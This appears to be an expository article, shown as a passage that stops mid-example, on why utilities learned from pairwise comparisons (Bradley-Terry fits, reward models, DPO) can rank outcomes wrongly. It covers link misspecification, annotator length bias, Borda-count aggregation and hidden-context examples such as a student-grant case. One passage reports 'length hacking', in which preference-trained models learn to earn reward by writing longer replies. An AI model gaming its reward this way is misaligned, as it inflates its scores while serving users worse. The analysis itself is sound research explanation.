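# Why utilities learned from comparisons can rank outcomes wrongly

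## What it means to learn a utility from comparisons and to rank outcomes wrongly

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Researchers often want such a function for qualities that no instrument measures, such as the taste of a food or the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply. One way to get one is to show people two outcomes at a time, ask which is better, and find the numbers that best fit the answers. Statisticians call this the method of paired comparisons, and machine learning researchers usually call it preference learning.

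The annotator is the person or AI system that answers the comparisons, and each recorded answer is a label. The learned utility is the set of numbers that the learner fits to these labels. The true utility is the set of values by which the outcomes ought to be ranked, and the learner never observes it. The learned utility mis-ranks outcomes A and B when it places A above B although the true utility places B above A. Distorted numbers in the right order still identify the best outcome on any list, but a mis-ranking can lead anyone who relies on the learned utility to choose a worse one.

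### Why people compare outcomes and do not score them

People are bad at giving scores, even though a score looks more informative than a comparison. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that an evaluator cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful number but can reliably say which of two responses is better. The main difficulty is calibration, because a seven out of ten has to mean the same thing from one item to the next. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that people find it far easier to state a preference than to keep their scores consistent. Comparisons also suit the sensory testing of food, where there is no natural scale and tasters tire if they have to judge many samples at once. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls that this work led to his interest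 in the method.

The same reasoning applies to machines. A programmer who wants a robot to scramble an egg cannot easily write a formula for a well-scrambled egg, though almost anyone can recognise one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. The team found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

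The statistical idea dates back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927), which started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens lie on a scale. The more consistently the observer picks one over the other, the greater the distance. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula and tested it on roast pork from pigs raised on different diets, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had published the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had 40 contractors rank the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3, fitted a learned utility to the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language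 model so that its outputs scored highly. Rawat calls this the predominant method for aligning large language models. A learned utility used this way is called a reward model, and the system's rule for choosing outputs is called its policy. Several newer methods, including direct preference optimization, do without a separate reward model, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026) show in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that many of them still use Bradley and Terry's formula.

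### Fitting the Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to utilities, the learner needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how utilities produce labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \sigma\big(u(A) - u(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $u$ is the utility. Two outcomes of equal utility each win half the time. A gap of 0.4 gives the better outcome a 60% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

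The model's link function, $\sigma$, is an increasing curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability of being preferred. Other curves would also work. Thurstone's reasoning leads to one based on the normal distribution, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two usually give very similar fits. Christiano and colleagues used a flattened version of $\sigma$. Because human raters sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons, they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even an overwhelmingly better clip wins only 95% of its comparisons.

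The learner then looks for the utilities that make the recorded labels most probable. If $w_i$ is the winner and $l_i$ the loser of comparison $i$, it maximises the log-likelihood

$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(u(w_i) - u(l_i)\big).$$

A comparison adds almost nothing to the sum when the candidate utilities made its result nearly certain, and a large negative number when they made it very unlikely. The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility changes no probability. The labels therefore determine the utilities only up to an added constant, and the learner can set the average to zero. If one outcome wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as that outcome's utility grows, so no finite value is best. A small penalty on large utilities fixes this.

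Bradley works through a taste test with 372 comparisons among four variants of a product. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%, and the fitted model's estimate is 83%. Nobody compared variants 3 and 4 with each other, but the model can still estimate a 62% chance that variant 3 would win, based on how each did against the other two. Being able to estimate results for pairs nobody compared is a large part of the method's appeal, since a language model can produce far more pairs of replies than anyone could label. Bradley also checked the fitted probabilities against the observed frequencies and found no reason to doubt the model.

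### The true utility, the labels and the learner's assumption

That check compares the model with the labels, but it doesn't test how the labels relate to the true utility. The utility that drives the labels is whatever annotators respond to when they choose, and it may differ from the true utility. The choice model is the learner's assumption about how a utility turns into labels. If the driving utility is the true one and the choice model is correct, enough labels on suitable pairs will give the true order.

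In a simulation, researchers can ensure that the labels reflect the intended utility. In some of their runs, Christiano and colleagues did this by replacing the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score in the underlying task. Researchers have no such guarantee with human annotators. Ouyang and colleagues say that training aligned their system to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

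More than one utility may also drive the comparisons. In Bradley and Terry's roast pork example, two judges compared three diets, and each diet appeared in ten of each judge's comparisons. The first judge preferred the first diet only once, while the second preferred it seven times, more often than either of the others. Thurstone wrote in 1927 that a group can safely be treated like a single observer provided the group "is not split in some curious way".

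### Errors that shrink with data and errors that do not

Suppose that the true utilities of A and B are 1.0 and 0.6, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with these utilities. A then wins 60% of comparisons in the long run. B will win the majority by chance in about one in four batches of 11 labels, but in only about one in fifty batches of 101. This chance error vanishes in the infinite-data limit, which is the result the learner converges to as the number of labels grows without bound.

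Misspecification is a different kind of error. It arises when the true source of the labels is not among the possibilities the learner considers, and more labels cannot change that. Halbert White gives the standard account of what happens then in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), and credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first asking whether such a fit converges. Under fairly general conditions it converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be right about the quantity the researcher cares about.

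The derivation is short, and Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives it in a few lines. As labels accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value. That expected value equals a constant minus a measure of the distance between the real distribution of the data and the model's, so the utilities that maximise the likelihood are those that minimise the distance. Pukdee and colleagues carry the result over to comparisons. For a pair in which A really wins a share $p$ of the labels and the model gives it a probability $q$, the distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is

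$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero only when $q = p$. The learner minimises the average of this quantity over all pairs, each weighted by how often annotators compare it. If some set of utilities reproduces every $p$, the learner finds it. Otherwise it converges to the best-fitting wrong answer.

Suppose annotators all know that A is better than B and B is better than C, but carelessly give the wrong answer 40% of the time, whatever the pair. The better outcome then wins 60% of the comparisons for each pair. No Bradley-Terry utilities can reproduce that pattern, because odds multiply under the model. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, A must beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If annotators see the three pairs equally often, fitting the model gives utilities of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. These imply 57% for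 each of the neighbouring pairs and 63% for A against C. All three percentages are wrong, and more labels would not correct them, but the utilities still rank the outcomes in the right order.

### A longer answer that wins

The order can also come out wrong when the model fits the labels perfectly. Take A and B again, with true utilities of 1.0 and 0.6, and let them be two replies from a chatbot, of which B is the longer. The annotators like long replies and, without meaning to, add 0.8 to B for its length. The utility that drives their labels is therefore 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, and B wins with probability

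$$\sigma(1.4 - 1.0) = \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60.$$

The learner assumes that the labels reflect only true utility, so it estimates that B is better by 0.4 when B is actually worse by 0.4.

More labels make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking. After 100 labels, its 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from about 0 to 0.8, wide enough that a careful analyst might hesitate to rank B first. After 10,000, it runs from 0.36 to 0.44. The chance that a majority of labels favours B is 75% with 11 labels and 98% with 101. With 1,001, the chance that a majority favours A is below one in a billion. When the annotators were unbiased, the true order had these same chances of winning the majority.

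Bradley's check of the fit would not detect this bias either. A fixed bonus for length becomes part of each reply's score, so the Bradley-Terry model can match the labels exactly however many replies the learner adds. The check can detect a bias only if it acts unevenly across comparisons. Bradley found in his own practice that when the model did not fit, one of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked and that swayed the judges.

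This kind of bias does not distort every comparison, because the bonus cancels when two replies are equally long. If the bonus had been 0.3 instead of 0.8, A would still have won, but with only 52% of the labels, and the learner would have ranked the replies correctly but greatly underestimated the gap between them. The order flips only when the bonus exceeds the true difference, so pairs with close true utilities are the most likely to be misranked. The figures here are invented, but Raheja and Pochhi list "length hacking", in which a system learns to earn reward by writing more, among the recurring failures of language models trained on preferences.

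### Whether the order survives

No choice model describes human judgement exactly, so the dispute is over whether the learned utility can still rank outcomes correctly when the choice model is wrong. Defenders of the method hold that most labelling errors resemble those of the careless annotators above, which distort the gaps between outcomes but leave the better outcome winning more often than it loses. Critics who look at pooled data reply that people differ, and that a single learned utility can then reverse the order of average utility. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that such a utility ranks outcomes by how often they win (their Borda count), which ignores how much each person gains or loses. Others argue that annotators may be judging something other than what the learner assumes, in which case even careful, unanimous answers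 can teach it the wrong order. A more sceptical view is that quite different true utilities can produce identical labels, so comparisons alone could never show which order is the true one. The most radical view is that no single utility lies behind the labels, because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking can agree with all three choices.

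## The case that the true order survives most labelling errors

Scores in the right order identify the best outcome even when the gaps between them are wrong. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, therefore ask only for what they call order consistency, which means that the learned utilities rank any two outcomes in the same order as the true utilities.

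Order is also easier to learn than the utilities themselves. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study utilities that are weighted sums of an outcome's features. When annotators make no mistakes and the pairs are drawn at random, a learner can predict the answers to new comparisons from a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of features. But for many distributions of pairs, the same labels cannot determine the weights.

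Defenders of the method expect the true order to survive a wrong link function. Their reasoning depends on what the fitted scores rank outcomes by and which labelling errors change that ranking.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by

Take a fixed list of outcomes, let annotators compare every pair equally often, and let the learner set each outcome's score freely. Write $p(a,c)$ for the share of labels on which $a$ beats $c$ in the infinite-data limit, and $\hat u$ for the learned utility. The learner maximises

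$$\sum_{\text{pairs } \{a,c\}} \Big[\, p(a,c)\log\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big) + p(c,a)\log\sigma\big(\hat u(c)-\hat u(a)\big) \Big].$$

Now raise one score, $\hat u(a)$, by a small amount. The term for the pair $\{a,c\}$ changes at the rate $p(a,c) - \sigma(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c))$, which is the observed share of wins minus the predicted share. At the maximum these changes add up to zero, so for every outcome $a$

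$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of wins for $a$ if it were compared once with every other outcome. The left-hand side is the number the model predicts. These totals must match, even though the fit can be wrong about every pair.

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C only 55% of the time. The fitted utilities are about 0.65 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.51 for C. They imply that A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 59% and A beats C 76%, so each prediction is off by 21 percentage points. But if each pair is compared once, the expected number of wins is the same under the original and fitted probabilities: 1.45 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.65 for C.

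If $\hat u(a)$ exceeds $\hat u(b)$, the model predicts more total wins for $a$ than for $b$, because it gives $a$ a better chance than $b$ against any third outcome and a better than even chance against $b$ itself. Since predicted totals equal observed totals, the learned utility ranks outcomes by their observed wins. Dividing each total by the number of opponents gives the Borda count, so the learned order is the order of Borda counts.

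Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for any pattern of labels, whether or not a utility produced it. Their proof also covers learners that penalise large scores, because the penalty adds a term to the left-hand side that rises with the score. In their simulation, the utilities from an ordinary fit agreed closely with the Borda count.

### Errors that leave the Borda order alone

Suppose annotators respond to the true utility $u$ through a link function $F$ that is not the logistic curve, so that $a$ beats $c$ with probability $F(u(a)-u(c))$. The learned order still matches the true order as long as $F$ is increasing and equal outcomes each win half the time. If $a$ is truly better than $b$, then $u(a)-u(c)$ is larger than $u(b)-u(c)$ for every third outcome $c$, so $a$ beats $c$ more often than $b$ does. Outcome $a$ also wins more than half of its comparisons with $b$. It therefore has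 the higher Borda count and the higher learned utility.

This result doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. The logistic fit would still put the outcomes in their true order if annotators followed Thurstone's normal curve, the flattened curve of Christiano and colleagues, or a straight line.

The argument works without a link function as long as a better outcome wins more than half its comparisons with a worse one, and does at least as well as the worse one against any other outcome. Mathematical psychologists call this property strong stochastic transitivity. The careless annotators of the previous section satisfy it, because they choose the better outcome 60% of the time however large or small the gap. The true order therefore survives their errors on a list of any length, not just three outcomes.

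Random flips are equally harmless in the limit. Say that annotators press the wrong button on a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons, regardless of the pair. An outcome that would have won a share $p$ now wins

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

The same formula converts the original Borda counts into the new ones. With 30% of labels flipped, it becomes $p' = 0.3 + 0.4p$, so an outcome that would have won 90% of its comparisons wins 66%, one that would have won 60% wins 54%, and one that would have won 20% wins 38%. The counts move closer to one half but stay in the same order. At 50% flips, every outcome wins half the time, so the labels carry no information. Above 50%, the order reverses.

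Labelling errors increase the number of labels needed to recover the true order. For the earlier pair that splits 60 to 40, flipping 30% of the labels raises the chance that the worse outcome wins the majority of 101 labels from about one in fifty to about one in five. Bringing that chance back down to one in fifty takes roughly six and a half times as many labels.

### Disagreement that averages out

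Accidental labelling errors are the easy case. Annotators also differ in what they like, and one annotator's view of a reply can change from day to day. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat all of this as hidden context and prove a second theorem about when the learned utilities still rank outcomes by average utility.

The utility that an annotator sees in outcome $a$ is its average utility plus a deviation $\epsilon(a)$, which depends on the hidden context. The theorem requires the deviations to be independent across outcomes and to have the same distribution for every outcome. A further technical condition rules out certain ties, and any continuous distribution meets it. Under these assumptions, the learned utility ranks outcomes exactly as their average utilities do.

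The proof compares Borda counts term by term. Against a third outcome $c$, the deviations of $a$ and $b$ have the same distribution, so whichever has the higher average is at least as likely to beat $c$. When $a$ and $b$ face each other, the difference between their deviations is as likely to be positive as negative, and the one with the higher average wins more than half the time. For example, if $a$ has an average utility of 6, $b$ has an average of 5, and each deviation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3, then $a$ wins 65% of their comparisons.

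This again amounts to assuming a shared link function. If all deviations have the same distribution, the difference between two of them has the same distribution for every pair, and its cumulative curve serves as $F$. The theorem gives good reason to expect that moods, slips of attention and idiosyncratic tastes will average out. It does not cover noise that differs between outcomes, as when a reply matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. The next section discusses that case.

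### Annotators who err less when the gap is wide

Sun and colleagues reach a similar position by assuming that people are more likely to label a pair correctly when the true utility gap is larger, with the probability starting at one half when the two outcomes are equal. For example, people can tell a good essay from gibberish more easily than they can tell two nearly equal essays apart. The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's model are both special cases of this assumption.

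Many labels can be wrong even when this assumption holds. Sun and colleagues calculate that only about 67% of labels are correct if the utilities of replies to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Most of the mistakes are on pairs where the choice matters little.

Their formal guarantee is that a learned order which agrees almost perfectly with the labels will also agree with the true order on most pairs. But if 5% of labels are wrong, even the true order agrees with only 95% of them. The best lower bound the guarantee can then give, for any choice of its constants, is that about 11% of pairs are in the right order, which is less than the 50% expected from random guessing. The assumption supports a much stronger conclusion through Borda counts, because when accuracy depends only on the size of the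 gap, all pairs share the same link function.

In more than 12,000 runs, the team tested the effect of noise when labels are limited. They used existing reward models as the true utility and simulated annotators with error rates from 5% to 38%. They then used each newly learned utility to pick the best of 500 replies. The team compared the Bradley-Terry fit with an ordinary classifier that estimates how likely a reply is to win, without looking at its opponent. When opponents are chosen at random, that probability is in effect a Borda count.

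With 40,000 labels, both methods chose worse replies as the error rate rose. The classifier's choices worsened less, and the Bradley-Terry fit chose better replies than the classifier only when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated annotators were designed to satisfy the assumption, so these runs measure how much labelling errors worsen the choice of replies at a given number of labels. They don't test whether human annotators satisfy the assumption.

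Close pairs can greatly increase the number of labels a learner needs. Ge and colleagues point out that learners can efficiently handle labels flipped at a fixed rate below one half, but under the Bradley-Terry model the error rate approaches one half as the gap between the two utilities shrinks. If every pair is a near-tie, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially as the permitted error falls. They restore efficient learning by assuming that the pairs are well spread out.

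### A wrong link and the right direction

Econometricians faced this problem decades before anyone trained a chatbot, when they tried to infer how much weight people give to cost and travel time from choices such as whether to drive or take the bus. If utility is a weighted sum of features, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged. The ranking therefore depends only on the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another.

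In 1975 Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator, which doesn't use a link function. It chooses the weights with the highest score, meaning the number of observed choices they predict correctly. This works because, if the better option in every pair wins more than half the time, no ranking matches more choices in the long run than the true one.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, explains that the noise only needs to have a median of zero on every pair, while its spread and shape can change from pair to pair. For example, annotators could be careful about medical questions and careless about poetry. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (2025) explains that zero-median noise, together with conditions on the features, identifies the weights up to a positive multiple. A fixed bonus for length violates the zero-median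 condition because it shifts the median on every pair of unequal length.

Manski's method has two drawbacks. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for more conventional estimators. And once utilities can be more complicated than weighted sums, Kallus doubts that the method can recover them even up to scale, because many different utilities predict the same winner on every pair. The second drawback doesn't matter to someone who only wants a ranking, since utilities that agree on every winner rank the outcomes identically.

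A learner can also keep the wrong link function and still recover the direction of the true weights. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which this happens in discrete choice models. The key condition concerns the features, not the annotators. Let $d$ be the difference in features between two outcomes, $w$ the true weights, and $s = w \cdot d$ the true utility gap. Among all pairs with the same gap $s$, the average of $d$ must equal $s$ times a fixed vector $m$, so that $E[d \mid s] = m\,s$ for every $s$.

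The reason takes only a few lines. If the labels follow a link function $F$, a Bradley-Terry fit with weights $b$ has to satisfy $E[d\,(F(s) - \sigma(b \cdot d))] = 0$, with one equation for each feature. Try weights that point in the true direction, $b = k\,w$. Under Ruud's condition all the equations collapse into one:

$$m \; E\big[s\,(F(s) - \sigma(k\,s))\big] = 0.$$

A single number $k$ is enough to solve the fitting problem. When $F$ is increasing, $k$ is positive, so the fitted weights are the true weights multiplied by $k$.

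Features with a joint normal distribution satisfy the condition. For that case, *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives the constant of proportionality explicitly. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan, 1989) extended the idea. *Posterior accuracy and calibration under misspecification in Bayesian generalized linear models* (2023) credits Li and Duan with showing that many estimators are right up to a constant factor despite a wrong link. Real features need not be normally distributed. For example, whether a reply contains a refusal is a yes-or-no feature, so it cannot follow a normal distribution.

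### Where a wrong link does reverse the order

The Borda argument assumes that the learner can give every outcome its own score. This is impossible for every possible reply to every prompt, so in practice a reward model computes the score from features of the text. Because of this restriction, an otherwise harmless error in the link function can make the model rank outcomes wrongly.

Suppose a reply's true utility is 3 points for every correct fact plus 1 point for every example. Five replies have true utilities of 30, 3, 2, 1 and 0 because the first has ten correct facts, the second has one correct fact, the third has two examples, the fourth has one example, and the fifth has neither. The annotators compare every pair equally often and choose the better reply 60% of the time.

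If the learner can set each score freely, it recovers the true order. If it has to use a weighted sum of facts and examples, the Bradley-Terry fit gives each feature a weight of about 0.05. The reply with two examples then scores 0.10 and the reply with one fact scores 0.05, although the one-fact reply is truly better. This happens because the ten-fact reply wins only 60% of its comparisons, while a weight that reflected the true value of a fact would predict that it wins nearly all of them.

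A wrong link can also do harm without reversing any pair. Developers usually train a language model to raise its average learned utility while limiting how far its policy moves from a reference policy, its starting point. The result depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Kallus shows that adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the best policy within a fixed limit. But if the error stretches some gaps more than others, training can favor the wrong improvements within that limit, even though the ranking is correct.

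### Learning the link from the labels

Kallus's remedy is to stop assuming a link function and estimate it. The method, semiparametric preference optimisation, builds on the same fact as direct preference optimization. With the most common measure of distance between policies, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy within the limit is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta},$$

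where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ a positive number set by the limit. A reply's utility therefore shows up in how much more probable the best policy makes it. For any candidate policy, the learner can take the logarithm of that increase for each of two replies and subtract one from the other. The result is an index for the pair. Direct preference optimization passes the index through the logistic curve to predict the label, while Kallus leaves the curve open.

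He develops three ways of doing so. The profiled method sorts the comparisons by their index, finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the labels, adjusts the policy to suit that curve, and repeats. The orthogonalised method estimates the curve by averaging the labels of comparisons with a similar index, and is designed so that small errors in the curve have little effect on the policy. The ranking method looks for a policy under which comparisons that the first reply won have a higher index than comparisons it lost, without estimating a curve.

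Kallus tested them first on simulated data with ten possible actions and situations described by 20 numbers. Each run had 1,000 comparisons, and he repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The labels came from the link function

$$F(t) = \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(t-s)\big) + \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(t+s)\big),$$

which behaves as if a coin toss gave one of the two options a bonus of $s$. With $s = 0$ the curve is logistic, and a utility gap of 0.5 gives the better option an 88% chance of winning. With $s = 1.5$, the largest value in the experiment, the same gap gives it 51%.

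All the methods performed well at $s = 0$. As $s$ grew, direct preference optimization achieved less and less true utility at the same distance from the reference policy. The ranking method, whose practical version also relies on a logistic curve, still performed well when $s$ was small but declined as $s$ grew further. The profiled method did less well overall, but its performance stayed roughly level. The orthogonalised method was the best at every value of $s$.

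A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated replies. A separate reward model served as the true utility, and Kallus generated labels from a similar family of curves. Again, the methods performed alike when the link was logistic, and direct preference optimization did worse than the others as the link became less logistic. This time the ranking method was the steadiest of the three new methods. Kallus ran only four repetitions, trained for 25 updates and scored the results on 64 prompts, and he advises reading the outcome qualitatively.

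Both experiments measure the average utility that a policy achieves, so they don't show how often any method ranked a worse outcome above a better one. The simulated link function was also increasing and the same for every pair, and under those conditions unconstrained scores and unlimited labels would give the right order anyway. The results do show that a wrong link function matters in practice, when data is limited and the policy has to keep its changes small, and that a learner can recover much of the lost utility.

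The orthogonalised method estimates the link without requiring it to rise, so a policy and its exact opposite can fit the labels equally well. Kallus chooses the one that correlates positively with the labels, in effect assuming that annotators prefer better replies more often than not. His guarantees also require the best policy to lie within the set that the learner searches. Otherwise, the learner may settle on a policy that fits the labels well but earns less utility than another in the set.

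Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, fit neither a link function nor a utility. Their algorithm makes a small random change to a policy, asks annotators many times whether the old or the new version did better, and moves towards the version that wins the majority of votes. They prove that it converges if the link function is smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric between the two options. It converges faster when annotators are good at distinguishing between nearly equal options. Like Manski's estimator, the algorithm uses only the direction of each preference, not its strength.

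### What the optimistic view needs

The learned utilities rank outcomes in the true order if all of the following conditions hold. If one fails, the ranking may still be correct, but this is no longer guaranteed.

- The utility that drives the labels ranks outcomes in the same order as the true utility. The length bonus in the previous section violated this condition and no other.
- One increasing link function applies to all pairs, so that the chance of an error depends on the utility gap and not on which outcomes are involved. Strong stochastic transitivity will do instead.
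- On every pair, correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the long run.
- Annotators compare all pairs equally often. When the choice model is wrong, an outcome that mostly meets weak opponents can end up with too high a score.
- The learner can give each outcome any score. If it has to compute scores from features, it needs features that satisfy Ruud's condition, or an estimated link function and a form of utility flexible enough to include the true one.
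- There are enough labels to come close to the infinite-data limit, above all for pairs that are nearly tied.

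## The case that pooling different judgements reverses the order

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that slips of attention and idiosyncratic tastes average out when they affect every outcome alike, but they argue that designers should not count on this. Some outcomes matter a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else, and the learned utility can then order outcomes differently from their average utilities. The argument treats average utility as the true utility, which is open to dispute.

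### What the learner cannot see

The labels for a reward model usually come from many annotators, and the learner receives them without the annotators' names. When two labels conflict, it cannot distinguish one undecided person from two people with settled, opposite tastes. The annotator's identity is therefore one kind of hidden context. Hidden context can also arise when developers combine labels given by different criteria, or when annotators respond to a passing mood or to facts the learner never receives, such as the day of the week. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that preference learning nearly always involves hidden context.

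In their model, an outcome $a$ has utility $u(a,z)$ in context $z$, and the annotator always picks the outcome that is better in that context. The learner sees only the share of wins across all contexts,

$$P(a \succ b) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathbf{1}\{u(a,z) > u(b,z)\}\big],$$

where a tie counts as half a win. Each label records which outcome was better, but not by how much.

### The student grant

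Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers to compare replies, some of which mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would prefer to read about something else.

Suppose that 80% of the students lose 0.1 from seeing the information, because it wastes a little of their time, and that 20% gain 5, because it helps them pay for college. The average utility of including it is

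$$0.8 \times (-0.1) + 0.2 \times 5 = +0.92,$$

compared with zero for leaving it out. But the reply with the information wins only 20% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit places it 1.39 below the reply without it.

The reversal doesn't depend on the exact mix of students. With these gains and losses, including the information has the higher average utility whenever low-income students make up more than about 2% of customers. It wins most comparisons only when they make up more than half, so the learned order is wrong at any share in between.

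The reversal depends on how consistently people answer. The students in this example act on a loss of 0.1 as reliably as on a gain of 5. If each student instead followed the Bradley-Terry model with his or her own utilities, the high-income majority would choose the grant reply 47.5% of the time and the low-income students would choose it 99% of the time. The reply would then win 58% of all comparisons, and the learned order would be right. Inconsistent answers help because they reflect how little the majority cares. If every utility were ten times larger, the students would answer more consistently, and the reply's share would fall to about 42%.

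Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this kind of pooling can reduce average utility. They assume that users have utilities between 0 and 1 and follow individual Bradley-Terry models, where a larger $\beta$ means that users answer more consistently. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If training can move the policy any distance, the distortion of ordinary reward modelling is at least about $\beta$ and at most of order $\beta^2$. If the policy has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

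An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion is about $\beta/2$ in both settings, and no method can guarantee lower distortion when each user gives only one label. These are worst-case figures, so they do not show how much average utility a typical population of users would lose.

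### How amounts become percentiles

In their Proposition 3.5, Siththaranjan and colleagues rewrite the Borda count, by which the learned utility ranks outcomes, in a form that shows what happens to strong preferences:

$$\text{Borda count of } a = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big].$$

Here $F_z(x)$ is the share of outcomes whose utility in context $z$ is below $x$, with ties counting half. Average utility is $\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$, so the Borda count differs only in applying $F_z$ before averaging. This function converts each person's utility for an outcome into a percentile among all the outcomes on the list, and the Borda count averages these percentiles.

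Percentiles shrink the differences between extreme utilities. If a person's utilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, raising an outcome's utility from 0 to 1 moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th, while raising it from 2 to 3 moves it only from the 97.7th to the 99.9th. Both improvements add the same amount to average utility, but the first adds sixteen times as much to the Borda count. However much the money matters to a low-income student, they can do no more than rank the grant reply first.

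The team tested this on outcomes numbered from 0 to 1, with a hidden coin toss as the context. Below 0.8, an outcome's utility equals its number $a$. From 0.8 upwards, it is either $2a$ or zero, depending on the coin. The average utility is therefore $a$ for every outcome, so the best outcome is 1.

An outcome below 0.8 beats all lower-numbered outcomes, and beats those in the uncertain region half the time, so its Borda count is $a + 0.1$. From 0.8 upwards the count is $0.45 + 0.5(a - 0.8)$. The count therefore climbs to 0.9, drops to 0.45, and then recovers only to 0.55. The best outcome has the same count as one whose average utility is 0.45. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about the work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that a neural network trained on such comparisons learned the same shape, with a peak just before the uncertain region.

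### Wrong even when every majority is right

The trouble can arise even when, unlike in the grant example, the majority prefers the better outcome. Proposition 3.3 shows this with three outcomes. A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. C has a utility of 2 for everyone. B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom get 0 from A. The average utilities are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C.

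A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. The majority is right about every pair. But A has a Borda count of $(0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.60$, and B has $(0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65$. The fitted utilities are about 0.44 for B, 0.29 for A and −0.73 for C, so the learner puts B first. B leads because it beats C reliably, though only by a point. If nobody had compared anything with C, the learner would have ranked A above B.

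A learner could avoid this error by using the labels differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that several other voting rules need only the share of wins for each pair. One of these, the Copeland rule, ranks each outcome by how many others it beats by a majority, and it would put A, B and C in the right order. It would still leave out the grant information, because most students vote against including it.

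Luck can have the same effect as differences between people. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) constructed an example with three robot policies, each scored on the share of ten subgoals it completes. A steady policy completes eight or nine subgoals with equal probability. An erratic policy completes all ten in 70% of trials and none in the rest. A weak policy completes all ten in 30% of trials. An evaluator runs two policies and prefers the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

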